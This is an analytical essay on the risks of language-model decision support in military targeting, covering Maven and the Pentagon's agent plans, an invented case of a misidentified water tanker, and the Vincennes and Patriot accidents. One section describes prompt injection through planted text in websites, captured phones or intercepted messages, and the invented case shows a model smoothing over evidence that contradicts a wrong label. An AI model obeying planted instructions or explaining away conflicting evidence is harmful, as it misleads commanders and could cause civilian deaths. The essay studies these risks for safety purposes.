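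Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, officials told Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Stanley now wants to connect supply chains back to procurement. Coupling may be getting tighter too. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that customers can automate parts of the platform to the point where a person approves a target and the software completes the connection from sensor to weapon.

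The next stage involves agents, models that carry out several steps on their own by operating other software. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set up seven projects, two of them for agents. Agent Network covers battle management and decision support, and Enterprise Agents covers office work. The strategy's rules on access may matter more than either project. Each part of the department had 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its system interfaces and data. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. New commercial models are supposed to reach users within 30 days of public release. The strategy's stated reason is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Perrow's terms, the department is deliberately removing separations between subsystems.

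The Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The department states that the network does not select or strike targets itself. Stanley counts more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI service, but the uses he describes are mostly reference work, such as looking up the US Code.

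According to Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven*, NATO bought its own version of Maven in six months without a competition. NATO's Vice Admiral Morley told Janes that officers need to be careful about how the system is "pouring data in and pulling data out". Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, also list decision-support products from France and China, but they had no exact information about how any of them works inside.

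Much of this work may be less finished than the announcements suggest. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Sources cautioned in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) that officials had disclosed very little about Maven's progress beyond "fragmented deployments". The Pentagon's AI office has since changed its name, and experts told Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that it should publish as much as it used to.

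### Eight systems and one wrong label

A headquarters with eight systems has 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. Suppose engineers have built fixed links for nine of them, and a person has to carry information across the other nineteen. If the headquarters instead connects a language model to all eight systems, those eight connections are enough to combine information from any of the 28 pairs in the model's context. A single question can also draw on several systems, and eight systems form 247 groups of two or more. By the same calculation used for pairs above, Maven's 179 sources would make 15,931 pairs.

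These numbers are upper limits, because access permissions block many of the paths and most questions need only two or three sources. Eight translations to a common standard would also connect all 28 pairs, as would Maven's Ontology without a language model. Adding a language model changes what can pass along each path, because it can carry anything that can be put into words, including mistakes, while a common standard carries only the fields its designers chose.

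An invented case shows how that could happen. Image-recognition software labels a civilian water tanker arriving at a town's waterworks as a missile fuel truck, with 58 percent confidence. Several assistants that run on the same language model then work with the eight systems during the morning.

| System | What happens |
|---|---|
| Drone video | The wrong label enters a summary as "a missile fuel truck", without the 58 percent |
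| Intercepted calls | The model finds a call about a late "delivery" and interprets it as fuel |
| Enemy supply map | An assistant adds the waterworks as a suspected fuel depot |
| Drone schedule | A drone returns to watch the new depot, and the same software mislabels a second tanker |
| Protected sites | The list shows a waterworks, last reviewed fourteen months ago, and the model writes that the site has probably changed use |
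| Friendly positions | No friendly troops are nearby, so nothing delays the strike |
| Aircraft availability | An assistant proposes an aircraft and a time |
| Target files | The draft cites video, intercepts and supply analysis in support |

The officer who opens the file finds three kinds of evidence, all derived from one misidentified truck. If only the nine fixed links had connected the systems, the label might have reached the map and the aircraft planner, still marked with 58 percent confidence. People would have had to transfer it to the other systems, and one of those people might have known the waterworks.

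A good model could stop the error at several of these steps, most obviously at the list of protected sites, but four mechanisms make this less reliable.

### One component behind several checks

Perrow counts a component that serves several functions as a danger sign. In the waterworks case, one model interprets the intercepts, resolves the conflict with the protected-sites list and drafts the file. If it tends to read ambiguous evidence as hostile, all three steps can go wrong together. This is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent checks fail for the same reason.

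A misreading shared by several checks can let many more errors through. Suppose a wrong label has to pass four checks, each of which misses 10 percent of errors. If the checks are independent, all four miss the same error once in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). If each check still misses 10 percent, but in 2 percent of cases a shared misreading makes all four miss the error, then errors get through about 2 percent of the time. That is 200 times as often, even though each check performs as well as before when tested alone. These rates are invented, and real ones would have to come from experiments.

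The Pentagon has already encountered one form of this dependence, reliance on a single supplier. CSIS reports that the AI company Anthropic supplied the language models for Maven, and that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained of being "single-threaded on one vendor" during a dispute with the company over contract terms. The department then raised the number of AI vendors authorized for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Having more vendors protects it against losing a supplier, but protects against shared misreadings only if different models check each other's work and tend to make different mistakes. Even then, the models would all read from the same data layer, the Ontology, so a wrong object there could mislead all of them.

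### What gets lost when data becomes prose

The sensor message in Fortunato's briefing has separate fields for the source, the time, the area covered and the probability of detection. The sentence "a missile fuel truck reached the depot at 06:10" includes only the time, so a later reader, human or machine, can't recover the other fields from it.

Without the source, a reader may also count one observation several times, which can turn a weak suspicion into near certainty. Bayes' rule gives the effect of *k* reports that a reader treats as independent:

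odds after the reports = odds before × *L*ᵏ

Here *L* is how many times more likely a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst sees a one in five chance that a site stores missile fuel, or odds of 1 to 4. A sighting with *L* = 4 raises the odds to 1 to 1, a 50 percent chance. If the same sighting appears in three documents and the analyst counts it three times, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a 94 percent chance.

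Software can prevent this by linking each sentence to the record it came from. Palantir promises users of its conversational tool that they can follow every step of an analysis. The links help only if someone has time to open them. They also have to lead to the original observation, because a link to an earlier summary would only repeat the claim.

### Plausible output

When a fixed link fails, the receiving system often rejects the message or shows a blank. Sometimes it does neither, as in 1980, when a faulty chip turned zeros into twos in NORAD messages that were still well formed. Such hidden failures may be more common with a language model, because it can write a fluent paragraph from a damaged or incomplete record. Kane and Chaudhry worry that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates and ranked targets will make operators too deferential. They cite a benchmark, HalluLens,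 on which leading models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. The percentages don't transfer to Maven, because they date from 2025, before the current models, and a model that can search a database doesn't have to rely on memory alone. The range does suggest that reliability varies widely across models and tasks.

A language model can also hide a warning by making conflicting information appear consistent. In the waterworks case, the protected-sites list contradicted the label, and the model wrote a sentence that made the two agree. A person comparing two screens would at least have seen the contradiction. The automatic cooling in SINTEF's example hides a failing part in much the same way.

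### Text that acts as an instruction

Conventional programs can keep instructions and data apart, so that a field for a position, for example, can't hold an order. Engineers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs outside text as a command, by sending the command and the data separately. A language model, however, receives instructions and data in one string of tokens. Developers train models to prioritize some instructions and to disregard commands inside retrieved documents, which makes failures less likely but doesn't rule them out.

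An enemy could plant instructions for the model on a website, in a captured phone or in a radio message that is likely to be intercepted. The model could also follow the wrong instruction with no enemy involved, because military messages are full of orders. An assistant summarizing this morning's situation might retrieve last week's order to treat every vehicle north of the bridge as hostile, and apply it after it has expired. If the model can call other software, the error may send a drone to the wrong place as well as make the summary inaccurate. Under Palantir's design, an agent's permissions come from its user or from a defined project. That limits which systems it can touch, but a misled agent can still misuse any permission it has.

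### Indirect influence on nuclear decisions

The most serious version of this concern involves conventional systems that are not formally part of nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) finds no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. Shanahan, a retired American general who oversaw Project Maven in its early years, worries about the conventional systems around them. Intelligence sensors, targeting software and language models that draft analysis all shape how leaders understand a crisis. Their output can enter assessments that later inform nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution, so the people deciding may not know that AI influenced what they are reading.

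Suppose the mislabelled tanker had stopped near a base for nuclear missiles. A summary saying that missile units were fuelling would be routine intelligence for conventional targeting, but an official trying to judge whether a nuclear attack was coming would read it very differently. Tracing every such path in advance is probably impossible. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and that many more ordinary networks feed them. He wants leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

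NORAD uses Maven. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that, according to a NORAD spokesperson, stable funding for Maven would help to expand AI-enabled command and control there. This does not mean that Maven feeds the missile warning displays. The officers in 1979 could dismiss the alarm because they had data from satellites and radars that the faulty computer had not affected. A similar check would be less useful if a language model had already merged the independent sources into one summary.

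Shanahan cites no incident in which this has happened. He also grants that some effects may differ little from those of older technology, and that AI could make crises safer by improving early warning. His case depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, and would hold even if that outcome were very unlikely.

### Why one general model might be safer

Supporters of systems like Maven compare them with what came before, which was seldom a tidy set of fixed links. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes the army's targeting process without Maven as manual, inefficient and open to error at every stage, from collecting data to granting permission to fire. Some analysts worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who was Maven's founding director, has said that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Tired soldiers who copy coordinates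 from one screen to another are also connecting separate systems, and nobody can directly inspect their reasoning either.

Fixed links also break easily. If eight systems each keep their own format and every pair exchanges data both ways, engineers have to maintain 56 translations, and a change to one system can break fourteen of them. With a model in the middle, they maintain eight connections. This improves several of Perrow's signs, because operators get information more directly and can find substitutes more easily. The 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop Maven in exercises, could add sensors that were not part of the original design. Stanley testified that his teams met some requests for commercial data in under 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran.

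A general model can also find contradictions that fixed links would miss. If no link joins the drone video to the list of protected sites, the old system can't compare them. A model with access to both might identify the suspected fuel depot as a waterworks and note that water tankers visit waterworks. An officer can then ask the model for the original image or the best argument against the strike, which a fixed translator can't provide. The model's explanation of its own answer deserves some caution because it comes from the same source and may not describe how the model produced the answer, but the officer can open any records it cites.

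Probasco also reports that about twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than two thousand people. With fewer people, there are fewer handovers at which a message can get garbled, but also fewer people who might happen to notice a mistake.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues see nothing inherently wrong with using language models in decision support. They object to the all-purpose "battle buddy" shown in some early demonstrations, which identified enemy units, analysed intelligence, proposed plans and sent commands to vehicles. Nobody can properly test such a wide range of tasks, and users will keep giving a conversational assistant new ones. But that breadth is also part of the case for a general model. A model that only summarized drone video would be easier to test, but it would have no information about the waterworks.

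The argument that a language model simplifies these systems is strongest where the model replaces old links and hand copying, and weaker where it is added on top of them. Public accounts of Maven describe both. Testers could settle part of the dispute by planting contradictions between a headquarters' databases, asking the model ordinary questions, and counting how often its answers mention the conflict and how often they explain it away.

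## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported a descending fighter, and nobody reconciled the two accounts in the seven minutes available. All the software involved was built for narrow tasks, so the case shows what can go wrong in a command centre without a general-purpose model.

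The main record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His team had the ship's radar and tracking tapes, so the aircraft's path is well established. The team had no recording of conversations among the crew, so much of what is known about them comes from memory. It also could not recover which buttons the captain and his closest advisers had pressed.

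### What Aegis did and displayed

Aegis, the ship's combat system, combines a powerful radar with computers that can follow several hundred contacts at once. It gives each contact a track number, shares the track with other ships over a data link, and guides missiles. It did not identify aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed in his endorsement of the Fogarty report. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Sailors inferred what an aircraft was from its course, speed and altitude, its radio replies, and the coded signal its transponder sent when the ship queried it. Mode II signals come from military aircraft, while any aircraft can send Mode III.

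Four large screens in the combat information centre showed every contact as a symbol, with a line for its course and speed and room for a short label. They did not show altitude. An operator had to select the aircraft at his own console and read its altitude from a small display, which showed the current number but not whether it was rising or falling.

### Seven minutes

The Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, had been firing at Iranian gunboats since 10:13 local time. Flight 655 to Dubai, scheduled for 9:50, took off at 10:17 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. This table gives distances in nautical miles and altitudes from the ship's data.

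| Time | Distance | Altitude (feet) | Aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | Just airborne | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The supervisor announces a military signal and a possible F-14 |
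| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Captain Will Rogers holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 15 | 11,000 | A petty officer reports falling altitude |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles leave the ship |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the *Vincennes*. The pilot had not answered any of the warnings. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he was probably listening to the airport's approach control and to air traffic control in Tehran, as a pilot would during a busy climb.

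### Six things that interacted

The people deciding whether to fire on the aircraft were also occupied with the surface battle. At 10:20 one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and equipment around the room. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate threat. He decided to fire three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the aircraft. He relied for the air picture on a trusted officer beside him, who was also handling the radio link to headquarters. The man at the usual air-defence post was inexperienced, so the tactical information coordinator, a more junior sailor, took the lead.

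The military signal probably came from a different aircraft. The identification supervisor's device queried transponders at a set distance, which did not adjust automatically to follow the aircraft he selected. He selected the airliner as it took off and did not change the distance for almost 90 seconds, so the device kept querying the area around the airport. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have answered, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s used. The main tracking system never recorded a military signal from Flight 655.

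Aegis changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis that draws heavily on interviews with Rogers, reconstructs the sequence. The Vincennes numbered the airliner 4474, while USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, numbered it 4131. Aegis matched both tracks to the same aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. Another American ship then gave 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack plane descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?", an operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on his screen, and read out the A-6's figures.

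The lack of a displayed altitude trend made a false report of descent harder to catch. Between 20 and 10 miles from the ship, the airliner climbed nearly 3,000 feet, at roughly 1,800 feet a minute. To notice the climb, an operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the new one.

The crew had set aside one voice circuit for senior coordinators, but so many others tuned in that it degraded badly and people had to keep switching to a second. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator might have called out distances that listeners took for altitudes. The two were easy to confuse because the aircraft was 15 to 10 miles away and 11,000 to 13,000 feet up, so "twelve" could have meant either. A shrinking distance heard as an altitude would also sound like a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, which is the rate that General George Crist, the head of Central Command, attributes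 to the coordinator's reports. This match is consistent with Fogarty's suggestion but does not prove it.

The crew expected an attack. An Iraqi missile had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark the year before, and the Navy forced out the captain for failing to defend his ship, as the Los Angeles Times' *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission* recounts. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence officers had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the area made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and two to airliners. The crew checked for a scheduled flight but missed it because the room was dark, the flight was late and the time zones differed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*.

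These faults reinforced one another. The stray signal led to a report of a "possible F-14", which someone then put on the large screen as a label. Rogers's staff repeated the identification to headquarters, which approved firing if the aircraft ignored a warning. Headquarters had no usable live data link, so it could not check the identification. Its approval looked like a second opinion but depended on the same momentary signal.

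### What the crew remembered

Until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the altitudes that reached Rogers were correct. After that, the controllers' memories differ from the tapes. One controller recalled 7,700 feet at 15 miles, but the tapes show 11,000. Another recalled 7,800 feet at 10 miles, where the tapes show almost 13,000, and told investigators that he could not get the number 7,800 out of his mind. The ship's message that evening reported the aircraft descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots.

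Fogarty found that the airliner did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. At least one witness had apparently placed a real reading earlier than it occurred.

This can't explain the reports of descent made before the missiles were launched. Crowe put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, though some crew members remembered the reports starting earlier. Three others supported the coordinator, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached the conclusion independently.

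### The reading aboard USS Sides

The crew of the Sides tracked the same aircraft with less advanced equipment and did not consider it a threat. Rochlin (1990) calls this the most telling comparison in the case in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*. He writes that the Sides crew accepted the aircraft as a civilian flight and turned to other things just before the Vincennes fired. Although he belongs to the high-reliability school, in this case he blames the technology and the way it organized the Vincennes crew's work.

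According to testimony in the Fogarty report, two sailors on the USS Sides saw a civilian code and a rising altitude, and judged the aircraft to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims. They recalled telling the ship's tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain, David Carlson, gave different reasons for dismissing the threat: the aircraft would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no radar signals, F-14s were poor at attacking ships, and earlier flights had been harmless. He could have reasoned this way even if he thought the aircraft was an F-14.

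The crew of the Sides also failed to pass an important message between two people in the same room. They had advantages unrelated to their simpler equipment, since their ship was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it. The comparison still shows that correct information was available nearby. No one on the Sides passed the sailors' identification of the aircraft to the Vincennes in time, even though the ships shared a data link.

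### A system accident

The shootdown is a good candidate for what Perrow calls a system accident, because several small faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen while the aircraft was closing at about six miles a minute. Rochlin argues that tighter coupling between units makes misunderstandings harder to contain and repair. He distinguishes management, in which people adjust as they learn, from control, in which they follow a model of events they assume is complete. He thinks training on Aegis prepared the crew for control, and that without Aegis the shootdown might never have happened.

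This explanation accounts least well for how easily someone could have broken the chain of events. The correct altitude was on a console directly in front of Rogers's trusted adviser, who passed on the coordinator's reports without checking it. Rogers could have fired at 20 miles but waited about a minute and a half longer. The extra time did not help because he heard mostly from the same people on the same circuits, and a delay is of little use if it brings no independent information.

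Dotterway's track-number account would make the accident fit Perrow's theory even more closely, and the tapes partly support it. At 10:22 an operator selected track number 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft at 11,900 feet, moving at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered speeds of 445 to 450 knots, although the airliner was flying at about 380. Fogarty rejected a mix-up of track numbers because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not address Dotterway's argument, which concerns the reuse of 4474.

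But the same readout put the A-6 some 110 miles away, which should have made the operator suspicious. Aegis dropped track number 4474 about forty seconds later, before the last reports of descent, so something else must have kept the confusion going even if the wrong number started it.

### Stress and "scenario fulfillment"

Fogarty looked for a psychological explanation because he could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony. He proposed that once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he unconsciously distorted new information to fit that belief. The report calls this "scenario fulfillment". It would explain why the coordinator reported that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. It does not explain the stray military signal, which came from a setting on a device.

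The evidence for the theory is also weaker than it appears. In *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), Nancy Roberts of the Naval Postgraduate School describes how a guess came to be treated as a finding. Five psychologists told Congress that stress had clearly contributed, but they had relied on the Fogarty report and its endorsements. Congress then funded a research programme on decisions under stress, and its researchers cited the Vincennes as an example. The Navy medical team that had visited the ship reportedly considered it "highly implausible" that five people would share the same misperception, but that quotation comes from a book by Rogers, who had an obvious interest in the claim.

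Rochlin's simpler objection is that battle is always stressful. If a warship's crew can't identify an aircraft under that stress, the Navy has designed the ship badly or trained its crew badly.

### Interface design and procurement

Ding, in *Machine Failing*, looks for the cause in the 1970s, when the contractor RCA was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of these systems during the Vietnam War, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. He recalls screaming at his boss about it and losing the argument. Navy reviewers spent only one meeting of a few hours on the software requirements. Three weeks after the shootdown, government auditors published a report, based on interviews done before it, that criticized the Aegis tests as unrealistic because crews could often guess when a simulated attack was coming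 and from which direction.

This explanation has an advantage over the others because someone had identified the flaw before the accident. Fogarty and Crowe later asked for much the same repairs: altitude on the large screens, a display of whether an aircraft was climbing, and an identification device that followed the selected contact. But Ding points out that the official report never mentions RCA.

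The display doesn't fully explain the shootdown, though. At 10:21 an officer noticed the aircraft climbing, jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the label wasn't changed. A climb indicator would have given the officer better evidence, but no one can know whether it would have changed Rogers's mind. Jaffe's account is also from memory, and the auditors criticized the tests in general rather than this display.

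### The captain's choices

*Newsweek* blamed an overeager captain in a 1992 investigation, which Roberts summarizes. The Vincennes was in Iranian waters with no merchant ship to defend, although early official accounts had said it was defending one in international waters. If Rogers had not pursued the gunboats so far, his crew might have had more attention for the airliner. He had also rearranged the watch so that his best air-defence officer sat beside him, which left the weaker officer at the post that was supposed to check incoming reports.

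Rogers's restraint at 20 miles does not fit the view that he was eager to shoot, and his temperament cannot explain why his crew gave him false information. The Pentagon cleared him and his crew, and Crowe said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he needed to rule out an attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. But that evidence was on the ship's consoles, and Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

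These explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest, because each covers a different part of the sequence, but they are not equally strong. Poor design accounts for the most specific errors, including the stray signal, the unannounced renumbering and the missing trend. Expectation and overload help explain why the crew believed the result.

### A general-purpose model in the same room

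No one has tested what a language model would have done aboard the Vincennes, so everything here is inference. A few lines of single-purpose software could have addressed the altitude problem without a model, by drawing an upward arrow beside the airliner or warning that a track number had changed.

A model's breadth might have helped more with the airline schedule. The model could have converted the time zones, allowed for a delay to the 9:50 flight, and detected that the aircraft was climbing along an airway toward Dubai. With transcripts of the voice circuits, it could have flagged that the coordinator was reporting a descent while the radar showed a climb. With audio from the crew of the Sides, it might also have relayed the remark about the pilgrim flight.

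The same breadth could have made matters worse. A model could have produced a persuasive account of an attack from the intelligence warnings, the F-14 deployment and the "possible F-14" report. As in the waterworks example, it might also have counted the label, the spoken reports and the message to headquarters as separate evidence. If Rogers had asked it what 4474 was doing, a good model might have interpreted the question as being about the approaching aircraft. A worse one might have answered fluently that 4474 was descending at 448 knots and left out its distance of 110 miles, which could have exposed the mistake.

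It is also unclear whether Rogers would have heeded a model's warning. The crew trusted one another over an accurate computer, so automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice unchecked, was not the main problem. A spoken or written warning might have got more attention than a number on a small display, but it would also have given the crew more to process during an already crowded three minutes and forty seconds.

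### How far one case can go

Like the Mars Polar Lander's software, Aegis performed as specified and still contributed to a disaster. A single shootdown can't establish an accident rate or show whether a general-purpose model would have raised or lowered the risk. Comparing the Vincennes with the Sides doesn't isolate the effect of Aegis either, because too much else differed between the two ships.

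The 150 radio challenges of the previous month could be more informative than the shootdown. If investigators had examined the uneventful ones as closely as Flight 655, they could have counted how often crews received stray signals or garbled altitudes, and who caught the errors. Frequent errors that someone always caught would suggest that good crews were preventing accidents, while very few errors would suggest that 3 July was an unusual coincidence. At least one encounter that June went wrong in a different way. On 8 June, USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing in Dubai, and the pilot turned as instructed, into a near miss with another airliner.

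## Accidents with narrow, purpose-built military software

Whether a general-purpose model makes accidents more likely depends partly on how the software it would replace fails. Besides Aegis, one of the best-documented examples of such failures is the Patriot, an American system of radars, computers and missiles that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Investigators have examined its failures in two wars.

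### A rounding error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a General Accounting Office report for Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar processes only signals from the range gate, a limited region around that point. If the object appears there, the computer treats it as a Scud. If the gate has shifted by 50 percent or more, the system can't track the missile.

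The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. Its digits go on forever, and the computer cut them off to fit a 24-bit register. The University of Toronto's *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors* multiplies the error in each count by the number of tenths of a second in 100 hours, roughly how long the battery had been running:

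0.000000095 × (100 × 60 × 60 × 10) ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud covers more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculates that the range gate was off by 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 metres after 20 hours and 687 metres after 100 hours. An error of 137 metres was enough to lose the target.

The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, noticed that this can't be the whole explanation. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by the same proportion, the error nearly vanishes when the computer subtracts one from the other. It turned out that programmers had written a more accurate conversion when they adapted the Patriot to fast missiles. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, but they had not inserted it in all of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a rounded time from an accurate one. For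 pulses at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, it calculated

*t*₂ − *t*₁(1 − 2⁻²⁰) = (*t*₂ − *t*₁) + *t*₁ × 2⁻²⁰

After 100 hours, *t*₁ is 360,000 seconds and the last term is 0.34 seconds. If the programmers had kept the old conversion everywhere, the error between two pulses one second apart would have been about a millionth of a second.

The Army had known of the drift for two weeks. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Officials assumed that other crews didn't run their batteries that long, because the Army had designed the Patriot to move every few hours. They could have calculated by simple proportion that the radar would lose its target after about 20 hours, but they didn't. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned crews about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the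 computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

*Machine Failing* argues that this was not a normal accident, because specialists understood the cause and had a fix. That seems right. Two conversions interacted in a way nobody had planned, but both were in one program, and the error grew so steadily that anyone with the Israeli data could have extrapolated it. The system was also loosely coupled where it mattered, since the crew had four days after the warning to do a ninety-second restart. Dhahran was therefore a component failure accompanied by poor communication. However, a correct clock might not have saved the barracks, because critics seriously doubted that Patriots could hit Scuds at all, as Skeel notes.

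### The two aircraft that Patriots shot down in 2003

After 1991 the Army came to rely on the Patriot's automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in far more crowded and ambiguous airspace.

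Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signal. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen.

The British board of inquiry concluded in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) that the aircraft's identification transponder had failed, probably because it lost power. The cockpit display might not have shown such a failure, so the crew had no reason to follow the procedure for an aircraft without a working transponder. The Patriot treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile. Its other criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had, and were broad enough to fit a descending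 Tornado.

The battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller view of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. It also thought that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

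Commanders now wanted a second look before every shot. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq when a Patriot battery reported a missile, and the command centre marked the track as one. Seconds later a second battery also reported the missile and judged itself to be the target. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes the official summary as finding that these reports made the operators "increasingly confident".

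The officer in charge at the command centre told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes he only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire. The official summary, as the Post reports it, states only that the centre ordered the launch. There was no ballistic missile at the predicted point, but the Patriot missile's seeker locked onto one of the jets. The shot, which the standby rule should have prevented, killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. A new safety device had also contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island.

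Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, proposed that when two similar radars follow the same aircraft, the pulses of one can create a false missile on the other. An Army history found only that interference could have contributed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. If Postol is right, the second battery's report was poor confirmation of the first, because the two radars may have produced the false track together. The officer at the centre would have seen one error that looked like two observations.

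### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a substantial success at missile defence because it engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the panel found that the encrypted identification signal had performed very poorly. The signal had also done so in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and radar aircraft did not share data as well as people assumed. Crews had also learned to trust a largely automatic system that suited heavy missile attacks, but this war had about 41,000 friendly flights.

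The panel puts the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, if a system recognized every missile but mistook one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, half its alarms would be false, even though it classified 99.975 percent of friendly flights correctly. The same arithmetic would apply to a language model that searches routine traffic for rare threats.

The panel recommended more operator control. Hawley agrees that crews need more expertise, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise a system that is right for hours and then wrong for a minute. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

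He also calls both shootdowns normal accidents, although much of what went wrong was predictable. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but that operator training never covered the problem. An investigator later told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley explains that specialists can predict what kinds of errors people will make with automation, but not when or how many.

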